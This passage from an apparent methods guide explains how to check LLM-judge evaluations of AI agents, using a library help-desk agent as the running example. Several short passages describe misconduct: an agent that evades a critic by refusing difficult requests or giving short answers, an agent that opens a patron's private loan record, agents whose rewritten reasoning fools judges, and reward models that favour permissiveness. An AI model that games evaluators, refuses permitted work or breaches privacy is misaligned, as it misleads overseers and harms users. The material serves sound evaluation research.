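Deferring to a reviewer can also be reasonable. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the judge is right in 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5%. The reviewer is therefore right in three out of four disagreements, so the judge should defer. If the reviewer is right only half the time, the figures become 37.5% and 12.5%, and the judge should keep its verdict.

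In the experiment with the false note, the supposed expert was right only when the uncued judge had been wrong, which was about a quarter of the time. But the judges had no information about how often the expert was right, and the note described a confident specialist. They were also influenced more by an expert than by another language model, and more by "definitely" than by "possibly", as they should be if they were weighing testimony sensibly.

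Some of the judges' other responses are harder to defend. A note with no source changed Sonnet's judgments more than a note from an automated checker did. An earlier score of 3.9, just below the pass mark, lowered GPT-4.1's rating of the creative writing as much as a score of 1.0 did. A judge that has just counted 200 correct records has far better evidence than its average accuracy suggests, so an expert's unexplained opinion should not outweigh the count.

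An experimenter could test whether the judge is responding to the reviewer's reliability or to the title "expert" by telling it how often the reviewer has been right. A judge that uses testimony sensibly would follow a reviewer with 95% accuracy more often than one with 50% accuracy, and would follow neither if a direct count contradicted them. If the stated accuracy made no difference, the judge would be deferring to the title.

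A library that wants to find its screener's mistakes needs a judge that has not seen the screener's tags, because deferring to them defeats the purpose of a second opinion, even when deferring is reasonable. In the messaging study, GPT-4.1 working alone was right on about 49% of all the samples, and the original classifier had been right on about 50%, so following the classifier's real labels would have been reasonable on average.

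### The purpose as context

A judge sometimes needs the statement of purpose to understand a criterion. The library's fourth criterion requires a ticket if the patron "mentions trouble paying". Suppose a patron hears about a fine and writes, "Guess I'm skipping lunch this week, then". A judge given only the criteria and the conversation could take this as a joke, but knowing that the library wants staff to handle difficult cases would give it a reason to read the message as trouble paying.

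The same statement of purpose can make the judge expect good work. If the prompt says the agent "protects patrons' privacy", the judge reads a favourable claim about the agent before the first message. When the agent then writes "I can't discuss another patron's account", the judge may accept this as proof and not look for the call that had just opened the husband's record. None of these studies tested whether a statement of purpose has this effect. But the wording experiment suggests presenting it as a requirement ("the agent should protect patrons' privacy"), because claims influenced the judge about three times as much as requests to verify.

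The library can also put more of the purpose into the criteria. If the fourth criterion specifies that jokes and indirect remarks about money count as trouble paying, the judge no longer has to infer this from the purpose. The staff can't foresee every case, so the judge may still need the purpose statement to interpret a word, but it should not use the statement to add requirements. If a patron mentions that someone stole her bag with three library books in it, a ticket would fit the purpose, but none of the four listed situations applies. The judge should mark the criterion "not applicable" and report the conversation to the staff, who can decide whether to cover theft in the next version of the rubric.

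## What does a blind critic catch, and what does it miss?

An expert's false note can't influence a judge that never reads it. For this reason, the library can have its criteria and verdicts checked by a blind critic, a reviewer that isn't shown certain information. The word "blind" means little unless that information is specified, since a critic that doesn't know who built the agent may still have read last week's score. Withholding each piece of information guards against a different error, but may also remove something the critic needs.

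| What the library withholds | Error it guards against | What the critic may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship (the model behind the agent) | Self-preference | Very little, since no criterion depends on the model |
| The statement of purpose | Expecting good work because the purpose describes it | The meaning of vague words, such as "trouble paying" |
| Earlier scores and verdicts | Deference and anchoring | Evidence that an earlier reviewer found |
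| The agent's own explanation | Accepting the agent's claims as proof | A good reason for an odd-looking action |
| The experimental condition (old or new version) | Expecting the new version to be better | Changes that affect what the agent could do, such as a new search tool |

Scientists also withhold information from themselves when analysing data. In *Blind analysis* (2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter describe a practice from particle physics and cosmology in which a computer program alters the values or labels in the data. The researchers correct their code and decide how to treat odd measurements without knowing which choice favours their theory. They lift the blind only when they are ready to accept whatever the result is.

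The library faces similar choices after the judge has finished, such as how to count the difficult cases from the afternoon when the ticket log was down. If most of the missing cases came from the new version of the agent, staff who like that version have a motive to leave them out. A program could randomly label the versions A and B and reveal which is which only after the staff have chosen a rule. This protects the analysis but not the judge's verdicts, which are still biased if the judge favoured the new version.

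### What the critic loses

A critic that cannot see the agent's actions can seem competent and still be useless. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and a program that inserts one faulty step into a correct run. Four of the fault types leave the final reply unchanged, much as the library's agent opened the husband's record and still correctly answered the question about the cookbook.

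A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. This looks like partial success, but the judge had received exactly the same text as for the clean runs, so it flagged those equally often. Mohammadi recommends measuring paired discrimination:

D = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

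Here D was zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 clean runs. Real conversations are messier than a simulated desk with inserted faults, so the library shouldn't expect a perfect score. But the library can use D to test any critic, because a critic that flags everything will also find every fault.

Withholding the correct answer from the judge seems to do less damage. *AgentVidBench* (2026), which tests agents that answer questions about videos, does not give its judge the right answer. The researchers wrote 50 fake trajectories that confidently stated the right answer but contained no tool calls or observations. These scored 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for genuine trajectories on the same questions, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. However, a trajectory with no tool calls is easy to spot.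 An agent that ran one irrelevant search before guessing would be a harder test.

The agent's own explanation is harder to deal with, because it can mislead a critic but can also point to real evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, made judges pass more failed attempts, and that warnings reduced this effect without removing it. But suppose the agent wrote that the husband had given his wife permission to see his loans, and a signed form is on file. A critic that never reads the explanation will report a breach of privacy.

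The library can ask the critic for a verdict before showing it the explanation, then ask again afterward. The critic should change its verdict only if it can cite something in the record, such as the form.

### Can the critic guess what is hidden?

Removing a model's name doesn't hide its style, which may be why the judges of medical answers favoured their own answers just as much without names. Style can also reveal the experimental condition to the critic, for example if the new version of the agent writes shorter replies.

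After the critic has finished, the library can show it 100 pairs of conversations, one from each version, and ask which conversation in each pair came from the new version. Guessing would give about 50 right answers, with a standard error of 5, so 65 would show that the blinding had failed. A result near 50 is less conclusive, because the critic may favour a familiar style without being able to identify its source.

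Another model could rewrite the agent's replies to disguise the style, but it might remove the evidence. For example, it could reduce "Are you still looking for books on divorce?" to "The agent greeted the patron". For some criteria, the library can avoid this problem by leaving the replies out. Checking the privacy criterion, for instance, requires only the calls to the loan system and the patron's messages.

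### Auditing the criteria

A critic can check criteria before anyone uses them. *LLM-to-Flow Distillation* (De Santi, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one while training a specialised generator of molecules towards a goal written in ordinary language. One goal is to produce peptides (short chains of amino acids) that attack cancer cells and spare healthy ones. The untrained generator may produce almost nothing that meets such a goal. A judge would then fail everything, and the generator would have nothing to learn from. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore writes an easier temporary goal, then tightens it in steps. A second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, sorts each batch of candidates into positive, negative and undecided, and the generator learns from the contrast.

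A separate call to Gemini 3.1 Pro audits each new temporary goal before it takes effect. The model that writes the goals is told how many candidates passed, but the auditor is given no training or evaluation results, so it can't approve a goal just for producing convenient numbers. When the goal becomes stricter, the auditor has to check that the new version keeps every existing requirement and adds exactly one meaningful step towards the final goal. It must reject goals that set numerical cutoffs, add aims absent from the final goal, define missing evidence as failure, or merely swap in synonyms.

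The trained generator scored 53.5% on a predictor of anticancer activity that was not used in its training, compared with 26.4% before training and 35.9% for the best rival method. These are computer predictions, and nobody tested the peptides in a laboratory. The scores also don't show that the auditor helped, because De Santi and colleagues report no run without it and don't say how many goals it rejected.

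Some of the goals that passed the audit look questionable. The fourth of the seven anticancer goals excludes the amino acid cysteine, on the grounds that it could make peptides clump together and become toxic. In another project, on peptides that enter cells, the auditor is told that the absence of cysteine is not a requirement. The ban may still be defensible, because the projects have different aims and the anticancer auditor could accept goals covering only one route to an effective peptide. The sixth goal adds that peptides should not be severely short of water-repelling amino acids, although the first goal already specifies them. This looks close to the kind of restatement the auditor should reject.

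The same model writes the goals and audits them. If it wrongly associates cysteine with toxicity, it will probably do so in both roles, and hiding the results will not correct the mistake.

The library could use a similar auditor when the staff propose a change to the rubric, such as deleting "mentions trouble paying". An auditor that reads only the statement of purpose and the two versions of the rubric isn't told that the deletion would raise the score, so the higher score can't influence its judgment. But it would miss a problem that shows up only in the results, such as a criterion that two judges keep interpreting differently.

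The staff can test whether the auditor is worth having by giving it ten harmful changes and ten harmless rewordings of the same criteria. If it objects to nine of the harmful changes and six of the harmless rewordings, D is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An auditor that objects to nine harmful changes and one harmless rewording has a D of 0.8 and wastes much less of the staff's time.

### Rechecking a verdict

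After scoring, the library can have a fresh judge score the same record with the same rubric, without seeing the first verdict. Suppose the agent meets a criterion in 600 of 1,000 conversations. If the first judge wrongly fails 5% of those 600 and wrongly passes 10% of the other 400, it makes 30 + 40 = 70 mistakes.

If the fresh judge has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, the two will disagree on about 129 conversations. If a librarian settles these correctly, only the five or six mistakes that both judges made will remain. But if the fresh judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, 35 will remain, with no disagreement to reveal them. Starting a new conversation with the same model hides the earlier reasoning but doesn't remove misconceptions the model learned in training.

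The alternative to a blind critic is one that sees the first verdict and looks for something wrong with it. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* with three models and seven biases, using 500 samples per bias. In one test, the wrong answers contained invented citations and the correct ones did not. A model first chose an answer. It then saw its choice without the reasoning behind it, analysed whether a named bias had influenced it, and decided again.

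This improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. Gemma 4 26B, a Google model, gained the most: its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6% in the test of preference for long answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by Claude Opus 4.6 in four of the tests. In the "warning" column, the model read about the bias before it made its first choice.

| Misleading feature | No remedy | Warning | Critique of a named bias | Critique of "any" bias |
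|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 94.8 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 80.8 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Claimed majority opinion | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 95.4 |

Averaged over all seven tests, a general critique achieved only a little over half the gain of one that names the bias, although Yin and colleagues regard it as nearly as effective. A library that doesn't know how its judge goes wrong should expect a critic to help less than the headline results suggest.

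In the test with invented citations, Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes when no remedy was applied. The critique corrected 28 of them, while the warning corrected 62. The critic typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but it left the verdict unchanged, labelling it unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. In the library, "Did the agent meet the criterion?" is therefore a better question for a critic than "Was the first verdict biased?"

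The design of the tests may also exaggerate the benefit. In the three tests that Yin and colleagues created (invented citations, confident wording and professional formatting), the answer with the misleading feature is always the wrong one. A critic that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score on the citation test. At the help desk, a reply that cites the catalogue is often right, so the same rule would often reject correct replies.

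They also checked whether the critic was reluctant to overturn its own work. They told Claude Opus 4.6 either that the first verdict was its own or that it came from a different model. The label evidently had little effect, since the results never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points. The verdicts came from the same model in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether a critic from another model family would find more mistakes. The main experiments also don't include a fresh judge that simply decides again, so part of the gain could come from taking a second look.

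The two methods can work together. A fresh judge decides first without seeing the earlier verdict, and if the two verdicts differ, a librarian compares the passages cited for each. The library should check passes as well as failures, because auditing only "fail" verdicts did little to undo the false expert's influence.

### Searching for failures

A critic can also look for failures that no criterion mentions, such as the greeting about divorce. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic of this kind together with the model that it criticises:

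1. The writer, a language model, produces a biography or a computer program.
2. The critic reads the request and the output, and names one requirement that the output probably fails. For a biography, this is a suspect fact. For a program, it is a test case.
3. An outside validator checks the claim, for example against Wikipedia.
4. If the failure is real, the critic earns the reward. Otherwise the writer does.

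Neither model sees a reference solution, so the critic has to find weak points in the output itself. The method relies on a simple piece of mathematics. Let R(c) be 1 if the output meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The output meets every requirement only if the product of all the R(c) is 1, and a product of zeros and ones equals the smallest of them:

∏ R(c) = min R(c)

One check is therefore enough if the critic can always find the worst requirement. Real critics can't always do this, but a good one greatly reduces the number of checks needed. RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. The gains were smaller for programming, where one model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6. A rival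 that ran about 40 times as many tests scored 55.9.

The validator is essential because the critic often reports faults that aren't there. In programming, fewer than half of its proposed tests exposed a real error. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random ones in the biography task, training made the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, slightly less accurate (60.7%, down from 61.9%).

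They also tried a critic that stayed the same while the writer kept learning. Over three rounds of programming, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In the biography task, the writer paired with the unchanging critic gave fewer correct facts per biography (17.8 instead of 21.6), although a slightly higher share of its facts were correct (82.5% compared with 81.7%). A help-desk agent could similarly avoid criticism by giving short answers and refusing difficult requests. The library therefore needs to keep the criterion about helping patrons when it acts on the critic's reports.

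Requiring the critic to name a fault in every conversation can make it invent more of them. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations contain a real failure. Even if the critic finds all 10, its other 90 reports are false. If it is allowed to answer "none found", still finds all 10 failures, and raises a false alarm in only 10% of the 90 sound conversations, it makes 9 false reports alongside the 10 real ones. The critic should also cite where in the record each failure occurs, so that a program or a librarian can check it.

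A blind critic, like a rubric written for a single answer, can't track the agent's performance over time because it looks for something different in each conversation. Instead, the library can turn the confirmed failures into criteria for the next version of the rubric.

### Inferring the purpose from behaviour

A reader who doesn't know the purpose can try to work it out from what the agent does. The staff could take 100 conversations, remove the agent's instructions, which may state the purpose, and ask the reader to list the aims the agent seems to pursue. If the list includes "ends conversations quickly", the staff have found something they never asked for and that none of their four criteria would reveal.

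*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) addresses a related problem. Developers often train a model with reward scores whose basis is hard to see, and the paper's method, Obj-Disco, aims to describe in words what those scores encourage. It uses copies of the model saved at different points in training, along with the reward scores for their responses. A language model reads how the responses to the same prompts changed and proposes objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Obj-Disco selects the objective that best explains what earlier ones left unexplained in the reward, and keeps it if other models can score responses using its description and those scores follow a predictable trend during training. It then turns to prompts where the explanation is still poor and repeats the process.

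To test the resulting list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the listed objectives and scored it with the original reward. In every setting they tried, it earned over 90% as much as a model trained directly on that reward. This shows that the list is a good substitute for the reward in training, but it could still be incomplete, because leaving out an objective with a small weight may hardly change the total.

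A misaligned objective can matter even when its weight is small. One reward model, intended to promote helpfulness, also encouraged permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. In one run, this objective had a weight of only 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice. Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, compared with 44.1% using a fixed list of 15 hand-picked objectives. A simpler method, in which a language model read a random sample of responses and listed objectives in one go, never found any.

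People also struggled to recognise an objective from examples. Participants saw responses from successive stages of training and picked the objective behind them from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples that Obj-Disco selected and 25.5% with random examples.

These results offer only limited support for giving the library's conversations to a reader who doesn't know the purpose. In a small comparison, Obj-Disco found misaligned behaviour in three of four runs with all the saved copies from training, but in only one of four with just the first and last. The library has one finished agent, with no saved copies from training and no reward scores, so its reader would have even less information and would be closest to the simpler method that found nothing. If the reader lists an unexpected aim, it is worth investigating, but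 a list without one is weak evidence that the agent has no unwanted aims.

The reader will also tend to miss aims that the agent serves by not doing something. In most conversations nobody asks about another person's loans, so nothing would suggest the agent is supposed to protect privacy. Several aims can also fit the same behaviour, as with the agent that sends a ticket whenever a conversation gets long. The staff can ask the reader for two aims that fit the record equally well and a new situation in which they would lead to different actions. They can then put the agent in that situation.

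## How can ablations show what a score depends on?

Suppose the library's agent scores 0.72. The rubric, the judge, the wording of the judge's prompt and the critic all affected that score, and the library may want to know how much each contributed. An ablation measures this by removing or replacing one part and leaving the rest unchanged. If the staff delete the statement of purpose from the judge's prompt and the score falls to 0.64, including the statement raised the score by 0.08 in that pipeline.

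Removing one part often also changes something else. For example, a pipeline without a critic makes fewer model calls, and a prompt without the purpose is shorter. Researchers have to rule out these side effects before attributing a change in score to the removed part.

### Trees, lists and extra calls

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a series of ablations on how models write and use rubrics. They took 1,500 items, half from HealthBench and half from RubricBench, because experts had already written criteria for both collections.

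They first asked whether a model finds more of the experts' criteria by building a tree than by writing a flat list. To build the tree, the model splits "overall response quality" into broad branches, then keeps splitting each branch until every criterion covers a single requirement. For the flat list, the same model writes all the criteria at once. A judge then decided which of the experts' criteria each rubric covered.

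With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the flat lists covered 52.2% of the experts' criteria and the trees covered 57.4%. Because a tree takes many calls to the model and a flat list takes one, Qian and colleagues added a control that generated flat lists with the same number of calls as the tree. The control covered 56.8%. At face value, most of the gain came from the extra calls, and the tree itself added only 0.6 points.

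The result was different with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. The trees covered 43.9%, compared with 42.1% for a single flat list. The control covered only 41.1%, so extra calls explain none of the trees' gain over the single list.

The control is also flawed because it averages the coverage of the separate lists instead of pooling their criteria. That average should be about the same as the coverage of a single list, so it is unclear why the figure rose by 4.6 points with DeepSeek. A better control would pool the criteria from all the lists, remove duplicates and cut the result to the length of the tree. It might well match the tree's coverage, since repeated runs of AgentEval's critic also kept producing new criteria for a while.

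### Placebo controls

Qian and colleagues also tested whether a tree helps the judge. They edited correct responses so that each one broke certain criteria, and the judge had to identify exactly the broken ones. In one version, the judge saw each criterion together with the headings above it in the tree. This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 4.3 points in all six combinations of judge and type of edit.

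In another version, the judge first picked the branches that seemed to contain a fault and checked only the criteria in those. Accuracy fell in all six combinations, by up to 7.5 points, because if the judge missed a branch's fault at the first step, it never checked the criteria there.

The headings may have helped because of their meaning, or only because they made the prompt longer. A placebo control can separate these explanations by replacing part of the prompt with text of the same form and length but without the relevant content. Qian and colleagues replaced the headings with mismatched ones from the same level of the tree and compared the two versions on two random samples of the items. The mismatched headings lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than 2.0 points.

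The meaning of the headings therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit. On average, the correct headings had added 2.6 points, and mismatching them removed 1.1, though this comparison is rough because the samples differ from the full set. The meaning made no visible difference for DeepSeek when a response broke a single criterion. The correct headings had raised its accuracy by 3.9 points in that case, but mismatching them changed it by −0.1 points in one sample and +0.3 in the other.

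A placebo can itself change the score. Wrong headings might confuse a judge, which would make the correct ones look more useful than they are. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two answers from the same model with irrelevant labels attached. For three of the five judges, the labels raised one side's share of the verdicts by 42 to 49 percentage points. An experimenter should therefore run three versions, one with the real part, one with the placebo and one with neither.

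An ablation can replace a score with random numbers to test whether the score's values matter. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a system that uses the judge's confidence to break ties between responses. Random numbers broke about as many ties, but they preserved only 160 of 312 correct decisions in one test and 130 of 255 in another. Counting only the broken ties would have made the random numbers look just as good as the judge's confidence.

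### Calibration and weights

A developer can also choose criteria by the scores they produce on sample responses, which Qian and colleagues call calibration. For each of 750 RubricBench items, they generated six responses of varying quality and had two judges score them. A program then chose among revised criteria, favouring those whose scores varied a lot between responses and little between judges.

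Calibration improved both properties. Variation between responses rose from 0.511 to 0.545, and disagreement between judges fell from 0.275 to 0.251. However, 17.8% of the revisions the program selected failed a separate check for problems such as lost requirements, vagueness and duplication. In the library example, calibration might favour "The reply contains a link", even though many patrons don't need one, because good replies often contain links and two judges will agree on whether a link is there.

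When the program applied the check before calibrating, no invalid revisions remained. This was bound to happen, because the same check was used to filter the revisions and to measure their validity. Accuracy at choosing the better response was 48.1% with the original criteria, 49.0% with calibration alone and 49.9% with both steps. Differences this small on 750 pairs may be due to chance.

The last of these ablations kept every verdict and changed only the weights. Accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% with DeepSeek as the judge, and between 71.3% and 73.3% with Llama. Shen and colleagues had gained 3.3 points on JudgeBench by using whitened weights. In this ablation, the same weights lowered the flat rubric's accuracy by 1.0 points with DeepSeek and raised it by 0.3 points with Llama.

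The weights matter little here because the task is to choose between two responses, and the same response often wins under any sensible weighting. Other scoring rules can matter a lot, as the pass condition for privacy did in the conversation about the cookbook. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested reviewers on answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted as a catch, Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the faults and Gemma 76%. When the complaint had to give the right reason, the ranking reversed, with Qwen2.5 at 33% and Gemma at 24% on the same replies.

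### Seven tests for the library

The library can run similar tests on its own pipeline. Before they start, the staff should write down the results they expect, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

| Change to the pipeline | Expected result if the score is valid |
|---|---|
| Use criteria from an unrelated purpose, such as a travel agency's | Nearly every verdict is "not met" or "not applicable" |
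| Replace the agent with one that does nothing | It fails every request for help and every difficult case |
| Ask for one holistic score, using the same amount of computing | The holistic score agrees with the staff's labels less well than the separate criteria do |
| Have the model write the criteria again | The agents keep their order, and their scores change little |
| Use a judge from another model family | Verdicts change hardly more often than when the original judge runs again |
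| Hide the statement of purpose from the judge | Verdicts change only where a criterion contains a vague word |
| Leave out the critic | The verdicts agree with the staff's labels less often |

One ablation replaces the library's rubric with unrelated criteria from a travel agency. The travel agency's rubric should have four criteria of about the same length and with the same weights as the library's. One might be "The agent confirms the passenger's seat before taking payment". If the help-desk conversations still score 0.60, the judge is probably rating its general impression of the agent.

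Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a test close to this one by reversing the meaning of medical criteria while keeping the responses the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. When they kept the criterion and reversed the response instead, the verdict flipped in 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B, a small and fairly old model, and another small model wrote the reversed versions, some of which may not have been true opposites. A stronger judge would probably do better, but the library can't assume that its own judge would pass.

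*Inside the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar test on the internal activity of 25 models that scored essays. Shifting the activity associated with one criterion changed that criterion's score, but shifting the activity associated with a different criterion changed the same score about as much. A model's scores for separate criteria can therefore depend largely on the same thing.

Scoring a do-nothing agent exposes a fault in the library's rubric. Suppose a patron asks for a cookbook, there is no difficult case, and the agent never replies. It fails the criterion about helping (weight 3), but it makes no false claim about availability (weight 2) and opens no borrowing record (weight 3), so it scores 5/8 = 0.625.

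*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In some tasks the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark mainly checks that the database hasn't changed.

The library can mark the availability criterion "not applicable" when the agent makes no claim, which lowers the silent agent's score to 3/6 = 0.50. The remaining 0.50 is harder to remove because silence does protect privacy. The library should publish the silent agent's score beside its own agent's, or make helping the patron a condition of passing.

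When the library compares the four criteria with a holistic judge, it should average four holistic scores for each conversation so that both get the same number of readings. The Agent GPA comparison did not match the number of readings. The library can also give a judge the whole rubric and ask for a holistic score, as one control in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does. If this judge does as well as the separate verdicts, the benefit comes from having criteria and not from scoring them one at a time.

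Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows that a judge's accuracy depends on which text it splits up. The judges labelled answers as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by a reference text, with incomplete answers counted as partly supported. On questions with several correct answers, judges that split the answer into claims were 7 to 16 points less accurate than holistic judges, despite using more compute. They checked everything in the answer but overlooked what it left out. Judges that split the reference text instead were 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than holistic judges.

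The library's criterion "Every claim about availability matches the catalogue" misses omissions, as splitting the answer does. An agent that recommends a book without mentioning that the only copy is on loan still meets the criterion, because it has made no false claim.

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a model write three separate rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks. With a fixed rubric, repeated judgments of the same code had an average standard deviation of 0.020. The average standard deviation between rubrics was 0.081, about four times as large.

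The rubrics were still about equally good at separating working code from faulty code. For all three sets of rubrics, the probability that a program that passed its tests scored higher than one that failed was between 0.818 and 0.842. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), overall accuracy also varied little across five complete reruns with different training examples, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. But *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote rubrics repeatedly for 45 test cases, 27 of the cases got mixed verdicts. Averages can stay stable while individual results change, which is another reason to rescore old conversations whenever the rubric changes.

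Changing the judge shows how much a score depends on it only if both judges score the same trajectories. *Autorubric* (2026) used a second judge but also generated new responses, so the difference between the two sets of scores reflects both changes. If the library's two judges disagree about the related agent's failures in particular, self-preference is one possible cause.

When the staff remove the stated purpose, they should read the verdicts that changed as well as the total, because a single sentence about what a score is for can change it, as it did with the scores for earnings calls. To test the critic, they should replace it with a second reading by the ordinary judge. If they only remove it, they can't tell whether the critic's instructions helped or any second reading would have helped as much.

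### Why single changes can mislead

Changing one part at a time can miss an effect that appears only when two parts occur together. Suppose the library tries all four combinations of two settings and gets these invented scores:

| | Purpose hidden | Purpose shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Judge from the agent's family | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Starting from 0.62, showing the purpose adds 0.01 and switching to the related judge adds 0.02. Someone who tried only these two changes would expect 0.65 from both together and conclude that neither matters much. The actual score is 0.72. The remaining 0.07 is the interaction:

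0.72 − 0.63 − 0.64 + 0.62 = 0.07

One possible explanation is that the related judge recognises a familiar style and the purpose gives it a further reason to expect good work.

If the library starts from the full pipeline, as most ablations do, adding the separate effects overstates the combined effect instead. Hiding the purpose lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.64, and replacing the judge lowers it to 0.63. These losses of 0.08 and 0.09 add up to 0.17, but making both changes lowers the score by only 0.10, because the sum counts the interaction twice.

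Qian and colleagues' full method combines the validity check with calibration. On one benchmark, removing the check lowered accuracy by 14.0 points and removing calibration lowered it by 6.2. They don't report results with both removed, so we don't know whether the two effects add up.

Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since seven parts that can each be present or absent have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 of the 16 combinations of four optional aids for an agent that prepares scientific simulations. A well-chosen half is enough to estimate the average effect of each aid, though it can't separate some of the interactions from one another. The library has a reason to suspect that judge family and purpose interact, so it could run all four combinations of those two and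 test the other parts one at a time.

Ho and colleagues also found that the most useful aid depended on the simulator. For one simulator, agents tended to leave out required files, so a check that stopped them from finishing too early helped most. For another, they usually produced complete files with wrong values, and reference notes and a search tool helped more. The library should expect its critic to matter more for conversations about fines than for questions about opening hours.

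### How many trajectories?

Suppose the library tests two versions of its pipeline on separate sets of n trajectories, and the pass rate is near p in both. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(2p(1−p)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the library needs d to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 16p(1−p)/d²

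The 16 is 2 × 2.8², rounded up. Lehr (1992) proposed this rule in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared* for rough estimates in medical trials. With p = 0.5 and a difference of 10 points, n = 16 × 0.25/0.01 = 400 trajectories for each version. A more exact calculation in *Sample Size & Power* gives 388 for a comparison of 50% with 60%. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so detecting a 5-point change takes 1,600 trajectories for each version.

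Many ablations are smaller than this. On the benchmark where calibration raised the score by 6.2 points, the percentages are consistent with a set of 129 pairs, so the whole effect would be eight pairs.

The library needs far fewer trajectories if the comparison is paired, meaning that both versions of the pipeline score the same ones. Suppose the original judge passes 240 of 400 conversations. After the change, 30 of these passes become failures and 12 failures become passes, so the pass rate falls from 60% to 55.5%. McNemar's test uses only the 42 verdicts that changed, which should split about evenly if the change had no real effect. Here the statistic is (30 − 12)/√42 = 2.8, clear evidence of an effect. With two separate sets of 400 conversations, the same 4.5-point drop would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

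If q is the share of verdicts that change, the library needs roughly 8q/d² trajectories to detect a difference of d. When 10% of verdicts change, detecting a 5-point difference takes 320 trajectories instead of 1,600. A paired sample can still be too small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, even with paired tests, 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on a well-known leaderboard fell short of the same standard (5% significance and 80% power).

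The library can pair conversations this way when it changes the judge, the rubric or the prompt. If it changes the agent, it needs new conversations, but it can still give both versions the same patron requests.

Some verdicts change whenever a judge runs again, so the library should rerun the unchanged pipeline before it runs an ablation. If 8% of verdicts change on a rerun and 10% change after an ablation, removing the part did not cause most of the changes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes this comparison when it tests whether verdicts change if the judge evaluates criteria one at a time.

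Averaging several runs reduces the judge's random error, but it doesn't produce new conversations. If the judge scores each conversation m times and the correlation between its verdicts on the same conversation is ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the same number of independent verdicts would give. With five runs and ρ = 0.8, this factor is 4.2, so the 2,000 verdicts on 400 conversations are equivalent to about 476 independent ones. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), each of 36 tasks ran 13 times, and the factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, where the 13 runs contained hardly more information than one.

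If none of the seven changes in the table had any effect, testing each one independently at the 5% level would give a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The Holm method keeps that chance to at most 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/7 = 0.0071, the second with 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. With p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.03 and four larger ones, only the first result would count as significant.

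The correction makes real effects harder to detect. To pass the strictest of the seven thresholds with the same 80% chance, the library would need about 60% more trajectories. The loss of sensitivity is much greater with hundreds of comparisons. For one set of comparisons with 100 cases each, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) calculates that the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Choosing one or two main tests in advance and treating the rest as exploratory would avoid some of this loss.

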